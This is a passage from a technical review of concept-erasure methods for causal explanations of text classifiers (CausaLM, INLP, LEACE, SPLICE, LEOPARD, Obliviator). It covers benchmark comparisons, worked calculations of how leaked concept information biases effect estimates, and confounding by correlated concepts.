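INLP predicts the direction of effects much better than CausaLM (an error of 0.59 against 0.78) but predicts their size less accurately. The original tests measured only size, so they missed INLP's advantage in direction. This does not fully explain why the two studies disagree, because INLP was also better on size for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 when the classifiers predicted two or three classes instead of five.

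Abraham and colleagues suspect that methods do better on CEBaB when they stay close to the original model. INLP removes directions from the existing representation, and the sampling baseline runs the original classifier on a different review. CausaLM trains a new encoder and a new classifier, so any difference between the new system and the original becomes part of the estimate. The settings for CausaLM also suggest that its classifiers used frozen encoders, while the classifiers being explained were fine-tuned for the rating task. If so, even the "original" model in CausaLM's comparison differed somewhat from the model being explained.

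The amount of training data may also matter. To keep the methods from learning the effects directly, Abraham and colleagues trained on only one text from each group of edited versions, which left 1,755 texts. The original adjective experiments had 37,120 training texts. With 48 texts per step and three passes through the data, the CEBaB version of CausaLM would have had about 110 steps to forget a concept, compared with about 7,000 for gender in the original experiments. The weight on forgetting, $\lambda$, was also 0.1 instead of 1. A fairer trial might have produced better results, though nobody knows by how much.

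Finally, the human edits are a harder test than the templates. Swapping Sara for Dan changes a name and a few pronouns, but a worker who changes a review's opinion of the food from good to bad may rewrite half the review. The opinion to be forgotten also carries much of the information used to predict the overall rating. An encoder could easily lose other opinions along with it, and a single control head protects only one of the other three aspects.

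These explanations overlap, and neither study tested them one at a time. The difference between average and individual effects and the limitation to removal both follow from the definitions. The influence of the small training set and the new encoder is more speculative.

### Training a model to predict the effects

Several of the CEBaB researchers soon proposed a method that trains on edited texts. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) train a second network, the proxy, to imitate the classifier they want to explain. The proxy learns to copy the classifier's predictions for ordinary reviews and its response when a concept changes.

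In the simpler of two variants, each possible change gets its own extra token, such as one that means "make the food negative". Training then works on pairs of an original review and an approximate counterfactual:

1. The original classifier makes a prediction for each of the two reviews.
2. The proxy reads the original review and learns to match the classifier's prediction for it.
3. The proxy reads the original review again, now with the extra token, and learns to match the prediction for the counterfactual review.

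After training, the proxy no longer needs counterfactual reviews. An analyst adds the token to a new review and compares the resulting prediction with the prediction for the review alone.

The other variant reserves part of the proxy's internal representation for each concept. To simulate bad food, it copies the food part from any review with bad food into the representation of the current review. The proxy is trained to make its output after this swap match the original classifier's prediction for the counterfactual. Only the copied part carries information about the change, so the proxy must learn to store what matters about food there. CausaLM tries to remove a concept from the representation, whereas this variant keeps the concept in a known place where an analyst can replace it.

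Wu and colleagues report that both variants achieved the best results on CEBaB at the time. The proxies avoid two of CausaLM's weaknesses because they can represent a change from positive to negative and they learn directly from the outputs of the model they explain.

They also need data that CausaLM doesn't need. The human edits gave 19,684 training pairs, which few other datasets could provide. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried 74,574 pairs in which the counterfactual was a different review with the desired aspect values, much like the sampling baseline, and they report state-of-the-art results with these as well. These pairs still require labels for all the concepts that should stay the same, whereas CausaLM needs labels only for the treated concept and its chosen controls.

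### A recent benchmark without CausaLM

Toker and colleagues question whether human edits provide a reliable ground truth. An editor changes as few words as possible, but a real change in a concept may affect other parts of the text. Language models imitate such minimal edits well. This may explain why their edits beat matching methods (which look for a similar existing text) on CEBaB but lost to them on the newer benchmark, LIBERTy.

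LIBERTy uses explicit equations to compute each concept from its causes plus random noise, and GPT-4o then writes a text from the concept values, an author profile and a template. To make a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the text again, keeping the noise, profile and template the same. For example, in the job application data, changing an applicant's gender can alter their education and work experience, which then affect the predicted quality of the application. The reference effect includes these consequences, unlike in the EEEC, where only the name and pronouns change.

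The benchmark tests eight explanation methods on five models, using job applications, descriptions of symptoms and interviews about workplace violence. CausaLM is not among the methods. Toker and colleagues mainly chose methods that had done well on CEBaB and had easy-to-use code.

LEACE, the only erasure method in the benchmark, removes the information about a concept that a linear model could read. It was tested only on the symptom data, where erasing a concept clearly means that the patient doesn't have the symptom. The table shows the results for that dataset. The order score measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes moves a class's probability more. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

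| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 |

LEACE does slightly better than the language model's edits but far worse than matching. It looks better at identifying which symptoms matter most overall. For one of the classifiers, based on DeBERTa, two of LEACE's top three symptoms were among the true top three. As with CausaLM, a method that fails on individual texts may still give a useful overall picture, but this is only one example.

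LEACE's results do not transfer directly to CausaLM, because LEACE edits a finished representation, while CausaLM retrains the encoder with an adversary. Outside researchers also cannot use CausaLM on models whose weights they cannot access, such as GPT-4o, one of the five models in LIBERTy. CEBaB is therefore the most recent of these benchmarks to rank CausaLM. For BERT with five possible star ratings, CausaLM came sixth out of seven methods on L2 error.

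## What leakage does to the estimated effect

After adversarial training, an attacker may still detect traces of the concept that the adversary missed. If an attacker recovers gender from the counterfactual encoder, the forgetting was incomplete, but the effect estimate isn't necessarily wrong. TReATE compares the predictions of two classifiers, so leaked information biases it only if the classifier on the counterfactual encoder uses that information.

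### Information that is present, extractable or used

Information about a concept is present if the vectors follow a different distribution for each value of the concept. It is extractable if a given kind of classifier can learn to predict the concept from the vectors. It is used if the task predictions depend on it.

Information about a concept can be present in a representation but hard to extract. For example, a representation might consist of two numbers, each 1 or −1, that have the same sign in every text about a woman and opposite signs in every text about a man, with all four combinations equally common. A network that can multiply the numbers identifies the gender every time. A single-layer attacker trained with cross-entropy can do no better than assign every text a probability of 50%, because neither number alone is related to gender. For the same reason, a single-layer sentiment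 classifier on a frozen encoder could not use this trace of gender, so the trace would not bias the estimate.

Feder and colleagues also trained attackers to predict the treated concept from the counterfactual encoder, and accuracy for gender and adjectives was only slightly above chance. They call this test a sanity check because it measures what a classifier can do with the representation, not how the representation encodes the concept.

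How well a probe can extract a property can differ greatly from how much the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes to predict six linguistic properties from BERT's word vectors. They then removed each property with INLP and checked how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it was right 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as INLP had.

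| Property | Most common value (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
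| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries were easy to detect with probes, yet removing them did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removal hurt word prediction, although six is a small sample. Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them by the end. When they hid the words to be predicted, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, so the effect of removal also depends on the task.

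A model can also contain two encodings of the same concept and use only one of them at a given position. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether BERT prefers "goes" to "go" after a subject such as "the boy that holds the keys". Linear probes could read grammatical number from both nouns and verbs. Removing the noun encoding from the subject harmed BERT's choice of verb form, but removing the verb encoding from the subject did not. An attacker that found the verb encoding there would therefore detect the concept in a form that the model does not rely on.

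Lasri and colleagues conclude that a model can use a property only if it is extractable, but does not necessarily use every extractable property. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) similarly describes probing as giving an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. For CausaLM, this bound holds only if the attacker is at least as flexible as the task classifier and takes the same vectors as input.

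The gap between what can be extracted from the encoder and what the model uses is probably smaller in CausaLM than in these experiments, where BERT had no chance to adapt to the removal. CausaLM trains a new classifier on the counterfactual encoder, and this training rewards using any readable trace of the concept that helps predict the label. Leakage is therefore a greater danger in the aggressive datasets, where the concept helps predict the label, than in the balanced ones.

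### How much the estimate shrinks

A short calculation, not taken from the CausaLM paper, gives the size of the bias under simple conditions. Half the texts are about women and half about men, and gender is independent of everything else in the text. The original classifier gives "joy" a probability of $m+s$ for a text about a woman and $m-s$ for a text about a man, where $m$ depends on the rest of the text. The counterfactual encoder preserves all information about the rest of the text. Both classifiers are calibrated, meaning that each prediction equals the true share of joyful texts among those with the same representation.

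Let $c$ be 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and let $u$ be the average of $c$ among the texts that share a representation. If $u$ is 0, gender has disappeared from that representation, and if $u$ is 1 or −1, it is fully readable. The original prediction is $m+sc$ and the new one is $m+su$. A share $(1+u)/2$ of these texts is about women, whose predictions move by $s(1-u)$. The predictions for men move by $s(1+u)$. The average movement is

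$$\frac{1+u}{2}\,s(1-u)+\frac{1-u}{2}\,s(1+u)=s(1-u^2)$$

After perfect forgetting, the average movement would be $s$. Leakage therefore reduces the estimate by a share $E[u^2]$, averaged over all texts.

The best possible attacker guesses the more common gender for each representation and is right with probability $(1+|u|)/2$. If its overall accuracy is $a$, then $E[|u|]=2a-1$. Since $|u|$ is never above 1, and the average of a square is at least the square of the average,

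$$(2a-1)^2 \;\le\; E[u^2] \;\le\; 2a-1$$

The lower limit applies when every text contains an equally noisy trace of gender, and the upper limit applies when gender is fully readable in some texts and absent from the rest.

In the earlier example, where the original classifier gives "joy" 0.60 for women and 0.50 for men, perfect forgetting leads to a TReATE of 0.10. Now suppose the best attacker is 75% accurate.

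If every text keeps a noisy trace of gender, the trace might indicate female in three quarters of the texts about women and male in the rest. The new classifier predicts 0.575 for the first group and 0.525 for the second. The original prediction was 0.6 for both, so the predictions change by 0.025 and 0.075, an average of 0.0375. The average change is the same for texts about men. TReATE is twice this average, or 0.075, which is 25% below the correct value of 0.1. If gender is instead fully readable in half of the texts, the predictions for those texts don't change and the others change by 0.05. TReATE is then 0.05, which is 50% too low.

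| Accuracy of the best attacker | Loss with a noisy trace in every text | Loss if gender is readable in only some texts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 56% | 1.4% | 12% |
| 60% | 4% | 20% |
| 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% | 80% |

An attacker's accuracy therefore gives a range for the bias rather than one value. This range depends on having the best attacker, because a weaker one underestimates $a$, and the true loss could then lie above the whole range.

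Accuracy can be even more misleading when the concept is unbalanced. In a hypothetical case, 90% of the texts are about women. The encoder gives one vector to 80% of all the texts, all about women, and a second vector to the remaining 20%, half of them about women. The best attacker is right 90% of the time, the same as always guessing "woman". Yet the estimate is 44% too low, because the new classifier can still identify most of the women with certainty. Testing the attacker on equal numbers of women and men would reveal the problem, since it could then reach 94% accuracy by guessing "woman" for the first vector and "man" for the second.

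With edited texts, an analyst can measure the loss from leakage without an attacker by swapping Sara for Dan and running both versions through the classifier on the counterfactual encoder. Under the same conditions as before, with gender balanced, the average signed difference between the two versions is $2s\,E[u^2]$, compared with $2s$ for the original encoder. The ratio of the first to the second, $E[u^2]$, is exactly the share by which leakage reduces the estimate. In the example with a noisy trace, the difference is 0.025 with the counterfactual encoder and 0.10 with the original, so leakage reduces the estimate by 25%.

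The gender and race datasets already contain the pairs for this test. The test must use signed differences, because taking absolute values would make retraining noise in individual names look like leakage.

### How errors can cancel

Collateral loss and retraining noise also change predictions, and these changes can make up for the change that leakage prevents. For instance, the earlier example could also include a place. A gym raises the probability of "joy" by 0.05, an office lowers it by 0.05, and both are equally common for women and men. The counterfactual encoder accidentally loses the information about place. The true removal effect of gender is still 0.10.

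| What the encoder has forgotten about gender | TReATE if it keeps the place | TReATE if it loses the place | Signed difference between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Everything in half of the texts, nothing in the rest | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the encoder forgets the place, TReATE is correct in all three cases, even when the encoder has forgotten nothing about gender. In that case, forgetting the place moves every prediction by 0.05. When the encoder has forgotten gender completely, the shifts from gender and place add up to 0.10 for half of the texts and cancel for the rest, so the average is again 0.05.

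Retraining noise of the same size would have the same result. With a weaker place effect of 0.02, the three estimates would be 0.10, 0.07 and 0.04, so the cancellation would be partial. Either way, the signed difference in the last column distinguishes the three cases.

TReATE's agreement with the ground truth is therefore weak evidence that the encoders forgot their concepts. For gender in the balanced data, the published estimate was almost three times what an ideal removal would give, so errors that raise the estimate must have outweighed any leakage.

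The adjective estimates were 3% to 7% too low. Under the simple conditions above, leakage alone could produce a shortfall of that size if the best attacker's accuracy was between about 52% and 63%. Much heavier leakage could also produce it if collateral loss offset most of the reduction.

### Substitution by correlated concepts

A classifier that loses access to one concept will rely more on others that correlate with it. Statisticians call the equivalent problem in regression omitted-variable bias. If an outcome depends on a concept with weight $\beta$ and on a control with weight $\gamma$, leaving out the concept changes the control's weight to

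$$\gamma' = \gamma + \beta\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in the average value of the concept between texts with and without the control.

In the invented political commentary, $\delta$ is 0.6 because harsh adjectives appear in 80% of the articles about A and 20% of those about B. After the encoder forgets the adjectives, the politician's weight rises from 0.40 to 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.46.

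Because of this substitution, predictions in that example move by 0.032 instead of 0.05, so the estimate is 36% too low. The formula for a noisy trace gives the same figure, because someone who knows only the politician can guess the adjectives with 80% accuracy, and $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. For two balanced yes-or-no concepts, the proportional reduction in the estimate is the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.2 lowers the estimate by 4% and one of 0.9 lowers it by 81%.

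Training the encoder to forget more thoroughly cannot fix this part of the error, because the encoder has to keep the politician as a control concept. The swap test doesn't detect substitution, because editing the adjectives leaves the politician unchanged. The new classifier would give both versions of an article the same prediction and appear perfect, even though the estimate was 36% too low.

An analyst can check for the problem before any training by predicting the treated concept from the labels of the control concepts. The accuracy of that prediction is also a baseline for the attacker. If the politician label alone gives 80% accuracy, an attacker that reaches 80% on the encoder may have found no separate information about adjectives. This check covers only labelled controls, but the new classifier can also use unlabelled words such as "refund".

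Substitution also affects attempts to reduce bias. Forgetting the adjectives increases the gap in how the example classifier treats the two politicians from 0.40 to 0.46.

### Accuracy when the correlation disappears

The best published evidence about use in CausaLM comes from the experiment where Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on the aggressive data and tested them on the balanced data.

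For gender, accuracy was 0.924 with the original encoder and 0.971 with the counterfactual one, which means 62% fewer errors. The reduction was the same for race. For topics, accuracy rose from 0.584 to 0.742, or 38% fewer errors. For adjectives, the reduction was 17%.

These results suggest that the new classifiers depended less on the misleading correlations, which an attacker's accuracy cannot show. The gender result also limits how much other information the training can have removed, because a classifier that identifies four moods with 97.1% accuracy must still have most of the information about emotion words.

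The results do not show how much use of the concept remained. Measuring that would require the accuracy of a classifier trained on the balanced data, because such a classifier has no reason to rely on the concept. If it scored 0.975 for gender, the counterfactual encoder would have closed 92% of the gap, but if it scored 0.99, the encoder would have closed 71%. The topic result is less certain, because the remaining 26% of errors could come from leaked topic information, lost opinion words or difficult reviews.

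Accuracy also ignores changes that don't affect the predicted label. A classifier could give "joy" a probability of 0.90 for Sara and 0.70 for Dan and still label both sentences correctly. TReATE depends on such differences in probability, so a classifier whose accuracy shows no sign of bias can still use enough gender information to bias the estimate.

### Completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured the trade-off between leakage and collateral loss for six ways of editing BERT's vectors. Completeness is how fully an edit changes the target concept as intended, and selectivity is how well it leaves other concepts alone. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low.

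Canby and colleagues targeted the grammatical number of a sentence's subject and aimed to preserve the number of a different noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". They trained separate validation probes for the two concepts on unedited vectors, using data in which the concepts were independent so that neither probe could rely on the other concept.

For an edit that removes number, let $p$ be the probability that the validation probe gives to "singular". The completeness is

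$$1 - 2\,|p-0.5|$$

For an edit that removes the value, completeness is 1 if the probe is undecided and 0 if it is certain. For an edit that swaps the value, completeness is the probability the probe gives the new value. The more an edit changes the probe's prediction for the other noun, the lower its selectivity. The scores below are for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

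| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Nonlinear swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The removal methods also had the lowest reliability in nearly all the earlier layers. The nonlinear swaps did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three.

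INLP, which removes a concept, and AlterRep, which changes its value, use the same linear classifiers, but INLP's completeness is 0.33 and AlterRep's is 1.00. Canby and colleagues attribute the difference to removal having no natural target. Replacing "boy" with "boys" changes the subject's number, but no English sentence has a subject without number. Removal may therefore produce vectors unlike any the probes were trained on.

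This explanation also makes the low scores weaker evidence of leakage, because completeness for removal measures the probe's confidence, not its accuracy. If an edit gave every sentence the same vector and the probe assigned "singular" a probability of 1 for that vector, completeness would be 0 even though no information about grammatical number remained.

CausaLM instead trains a new classifier on the counterfactual encoder's vectors. Those vectors are therefore within the classifier's training distribution, but it can also learn to use any information about the concept that leaked. Canby and colleagues draw the same distinction between interpreting a fixed model and training a new one after removal, so their scores don't predict how complete CausaLM's forgetting is.

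They also found that more complete edits usually had a larger measured effect, reducing BERT's accuracy at choosing the right verb form further below its original 98.6%. This fits the calculation above, in which leakage makes a concept look less important.

However, the experiment cannot show that the larger effects were closer to the truth, because the true effect is unknown. The nonlinear methods reduced accuracy most at strong settings where selectivity was poor, so some of the effect probably came from damage to other information. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, warn that powerful edits make it hard to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the target concept or from this kind of damage.

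*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies these measures to LLaMA and Pythia-70M, models that generate text one token at a time. An experiment linking leakage to errors in the effect estimate would also need a known effect, which the CausaLM gender data could supply. Researchers could train several encoders with different amounts of forgetting, then compare each encoder's attacker accuracy with the error of its estimate.

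### What a user can report

Reporting the attacker's accuracy alongside an effect estimate makes the estimate easier to judge. The attacker's test data should contain equal numbers of texts for each value of the concept. One attacker should have the same design as the task classifier and take the same vectors as input, because that attacker comes closest to measuring what the classifier could use. A more flexible attacker is useful if the encoder's weights can change during task training, since that training could make a hidden trace of the concept usable by the classifier.

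Comparing estimates at several values of $\lambda$ helps separate leakage from collateral loss. A higher $\lambda$ should reduce leakage, so the estimate should rise at first and then level off. If it rises again while accuracy on the control concepts falls, collateral loss is probably causing the second rise. A stable estimate can still be wrong, as in the example with the lost place, where it stayed at 0.10 however much the encoder forgot.

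A placebo concept, such as the day of the week in the mood texts, fairly tests the procedure's side effects only if the encoder already represents it. If the labels were random, the adversary would have almost nothing to learn and the encoder almost nothing to forget, so the test would be too easy to pass.

The placebo should also require a similar amount of forgetting. When Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove grammatical relations from BERT's vectors, it deleted 738 of the 768 directions, and word accuracy fell to 7.1%. Deleting as many random directions reduced accuracy to 12.3%, so most of the damage came from the amount removed.

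Elazar and colleagues used another control that could be adapted to CausaLM. After removing a property, they gave the model its true value as an extra input and retrained the later layers. Word accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for five of the six properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing them had also destroyed other information. A CausaLM user could add the true gender label to the new classifier's input. Any remaining difference from the original predictions would measure collateral loss and retraining noise in that encoder.

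These measurements give a range for the removal effect. Suppose the estimate is 0.12, other shifts average 0.04 and the attacker's accuracy is 75%. The other shifts could have raised or lowered the estimate by up to 0.04, so the part due to the concept is between 0.08 and 0.16. Leakage has reduced that part by 25% to 50%, so the removal effect is between 0.08 / 0.75 = 0.11 and 0.16 / 0.50 = 0.32. With an attacker accuracy of 56%, the range would be 0.08 to 0.18.

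These ranges assume that the calculation's simple conditions hold and that no correlated concept acts as a substitute. Edited pairs can narrow the ranges. If the swap test showed a loss of exactly 25%, the range for the 75% attacker would shrink to between 0.11 and 0.21.

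## Other ways to remove the concept

Much of the uncertainty in a CausaLM estimate comes from not knowing how much of the concept remains after adversarial training. Several other methods edit the vectors the encoder produces instead of changing its weights. Some come with a proof about what a classifier can still extract from the edited vectors, and many let the analyst keep the original classifier. Most of these methods have no equivalent of CausaLM's control heads, which is a serious weakness when concepts correlate.

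### Removing one direction at a time

INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors. Its score is a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, so its weights define a direction.
2. Subtract from every vector the part that lies along this direction. The classifier now gives every text the same score.
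3. Train a new linear classifier on the edited vectors and repeat, until none does better than guessing the most common value.

Each round of INLP removes one dimension if the concept has two values. Ravfogel and colleagues apply INLP to a trained text classifier by editing the encoder's output, freezing the encoder and refitting only the last layer.

The number of rounds is the main problem. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran 20 rounds to remove part-of-speech information from BERT. This deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance. As in *Amnesic Probing*, deleting so many dimensions does damage beyond removing the concept.

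Orgad and Belinkov measured the damage in a sentiment task, with the writer's race as the concept to remove. INLP lowered accuracy from 0.779 to 0.756 with BERT, but from 0.775 to 0.633 with DeBERTa, another encoder. They balanced the test data by race within each sentiment label, so race could not have helped predict sentiment. Most of DeBERTa's 14-point drop therefore probably comes from losing information other than race.

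*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, by Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), proposes mean projection, which removes the direction from one group's average vector to the other's. For gender in word vectors, one projection was about as effective against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less. However, INLP scored better on one test of biased word associations.

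### LEACE

Linear guardedness means that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than the best constant guess. Belrose and colleagues proved that, for cross-entropy loss, this holds exactly when all groups have the same average vector. A linear classifier's average score for a group, such as women, equals its score for the group's average vector. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at that average score. If all groups have the same average vector, the classifier therefore does no better than always guessing its score for that vector.

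Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the linear edit, with a constant shift allowed, that does so with the smallest mean squared change to the vectors:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - E[X])$$

$W$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions and their dimensions are uncorrelated. $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from the original vector. For a concept with two values, this simplifies to

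$$r(x) = x - m\,\frac{m^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{m^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}m}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the two group averages, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, LEACE then removes at most one direction.

In an example with four equally common texts, $c$ is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and $k$ is 1 for a gym and −1 for an office. The encoder produces the vector $(c+k,\ k)$, so its first number mixes gender with place. The average vectors for women and men differ by $m = (2, 0)$. The formula then subtracts the second number from the first to get $c$, and subtracts $c$ from the first number.

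| Text | Original vector | After LEACE | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, gym | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Woman, office | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| Man, gym | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Man, office | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

LEACE removes gender completely and keeps the place, with a mean squared change of 1. Mean projection sets the first number to zero, with a mean squared change of 2. INLP deletes the direction its classifier used, $(1, -1)$, but afterwards women still average 0.5 and men −0.5. A second round would be needed to make the averages equal, but it would delete the only remaining direction and the place with it.

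### Confounding comes back

The example favors LEACE because gender and place are independent. The invented political articles are a harder case. Let $a$ be 1 for harsh adjectives and −1 otherwise, let $b$ be 1 for politician A and −1 for B, and let the encoder produce the vector $(a, b)$. The original classifier's probability of "negative" is then $0.55 + 0.05a + 0.20b$, so removing the adjectives should change each prediction by 0.05.

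LEACE turns the vector into $(0,\ b - 0.6a)$. It has to change the second number because articles with harsh adjectives are mostly about A, and their average must match that of the other articles. Applied to the edited vectors, the original classifier gives these predictions:

| Articles | Original | After LEACE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A, harsh adjectives | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.17 |
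| Politician A, no harsh adjectives | 0.70 | 0.87 | +0.17 |
| Politician B, harsh adjectives | 0.40 | 0.23 | −0.17 |
| Politician B, no harsh adjectives | 0.30 | 0.47 | +0.17 |

The estimate of 0.17 is more than three times the correct value of 0.05. It is exactly half of 0.34, the confounded difference between articles with and without harsh adjectives, whereas the correct value is half of the causal effect, 0.10. LEACE therefore reproduces the error that causal methods are supposed to avoid. INLP does worse because, after it deletes the adjectives, the politician still predicts them with 80% accuracy. A second round then deletes the politician too, which raises the average change to 0.23.

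Conditional forgetting, which compares only articles about the same politician, solves the problem in this example. Within each politician's articles, the averages for harsh and other articles differ only in the first number. Setting that number to zero keeps the information about the politician and changes every prediction by 0.05.

Some work on concept removal already considers groups within a dataset separately. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that gender could be hidden across a whole dataset of biographies but still detectable among the nurses, so in some experiments they trained each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise distinguishes guardedness across a whole dataset from guardedness within each value of the task label. To estimate an effect, one would use the values of the control concept instead of the task label.

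### What a linear guarantee leaves open

Nonlinear classifiers may still recover a linearly guarded concept. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of INLP to word vectors from which a linear classifier had identified gender bias with 100% accuracy. Linear classification accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

LEACE may leave the vectors unchanged. In the earlier example, where two numbers have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, both numbers average zero in each group, so LEACE removes nothing. When the adjectives correlate with the politician, LEACE can also leave a non-linear trace of them. In the political example, the edited numbers are 0.4, 1.6, −1.6 and −0.4, one for each kind of article, so a flexible attacker can identify the adjectives every time.

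Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee covers average loss but not accuracy. Suppose every man's vector is the single number 0, while half of the women's are 1 and half are −1. Both groups average 0, but the rule "above 0.5 means woman" is right for 75% of the texts if women and men are equally common. Training with cross-entropy would not find this rule, because it would give the number a weight of zero.

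Belrose and colleagues, citing Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2023), note that when a classifier has several classes, a second classifier can also recover the removed concept from the first one's probabilities. Suppose a mood classifier gives a text with the number $z$ the scores $2z$ for joy, 0 for sadness and $-2z$ for anger. Converting these scores to probabilities is non-linear. Sadness gets a probability of 0.33 for every man and 0.12 for every woman, so the second classifier can identify gender perfectly.

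Even without a second classifier, this leakage can bias an effect estimate for CausaLM's four-mood task after a perfect linear edit, because the mood predictions themselves still depend on gender.

Where the edit is made also matters. If the task classifier is a single layer on a frozen encoder, editing the classifier's input covers everything it can use. In the CausaLM experiments, that input includes the token vectors as well as the summary vector, so editing only the summary vector would not be enough. If the edit is made in an earlier layer, later layers can use non-linear traces of the concept. Retraining the whole encoder could in principle remove these traces, but adversarial training does not prove that they are gone.

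### Keeping or refitting the classifier

CausaLM has to train a new classifier for its new encoder, but when a method edits the vectors instead, they often stay close enough to the originals that the old classifier still works. The estimate is then not affected by noise from retraining or by a new classifier learning to use other features in place of the removed concept.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors for a set of biographies, and a classifier predicted each person's profession from the vectors. They also measured how much the share of people in each profession whom the classifier identified correctly differed between women and men.

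| Vectors and classifier | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, before refitting | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting restored about two thirds of the gap that LEACE had removed. A likely reason is that LEACE equalised women and men across the whole dataset but not within each profession. Only the version without refitting tests the existing classifier's reliance on gender.

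*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proved that many linear methods lead to the same predictions once the classifier is refitted. This holds when the methods are projections that delete the same directions and the classifier is linear and refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Replacing CausaLM's adversary with LEACE would then give the same estimate as replacing it with mean projection.

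With the original classifier, the estimated effect depends on the removal method. Suppose the classifier uses only the first number in the gender and place example. LEACE changes each score by 1, which is gender's contribution. Mean projection changes two scores by 2 and leaves the others unchanged, because it also removes the place from the first number.

Holstege and colleagues designed SPLICE for cases like this. It meets the same condition as LEACE but also leaves the covariance between the vectors and a second label unchanged. When they refitted classifiers with regularisation, the classifiers kept more accuracy with SPLICE than with LEACE as the correlation between task and concept grew.

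An analyst could use the control concept as SPLICE's second label, but this is weaker than a control head. In the political example, SPLICE can preserve the covariance with the politician, but the predictions still change by 0.17 on average. This is because SPLICE preserves an average relationship, and the number that represents each article's politician still shifts with the adjectives.

### Erasing non-linear traces

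Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to match the groups' whole distributions instead of only their averages. Their method, LEOPARD, learns a projection that minimises a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. To compute it, one adds the average similarity of pairs within one group to that within the other, then subtracts twice the average similarity of pairs from different groups. With a suitable measure of similarity, the distance is zero only if the distributions are identical.

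The analyst chooses how many dimensions to keep. In the example of the two numbers whose signs match only for women, LEOPARD could delete either one. The other would be 1 or −1 equally often for both genders, so gender would be gone, along with anything else the deleted number represented. Matching distributions approximately can leave small differences in the averages, so a second version first applies a form of LEACE. Saillenfest and Lemberger report state-of-the-art non-linear erasure on standard text benchmarks.

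Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) allow the edit itself to be non-linear in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. They minimise a measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which they estimate from $n$ texts as

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH)$$

$K$ contains the similarity of every pair of representations, $L$ contains the similarity of every pair of concept values, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The resulting measure of dependence is large when texts with similar representations tend to share the same concept value. In each round, Obliviator trains a small network to lower this dependence while keeping the new vectors related to the old ones. It then rearranges the new vectors so that the information worth keeping is easier to preserve in the next round.

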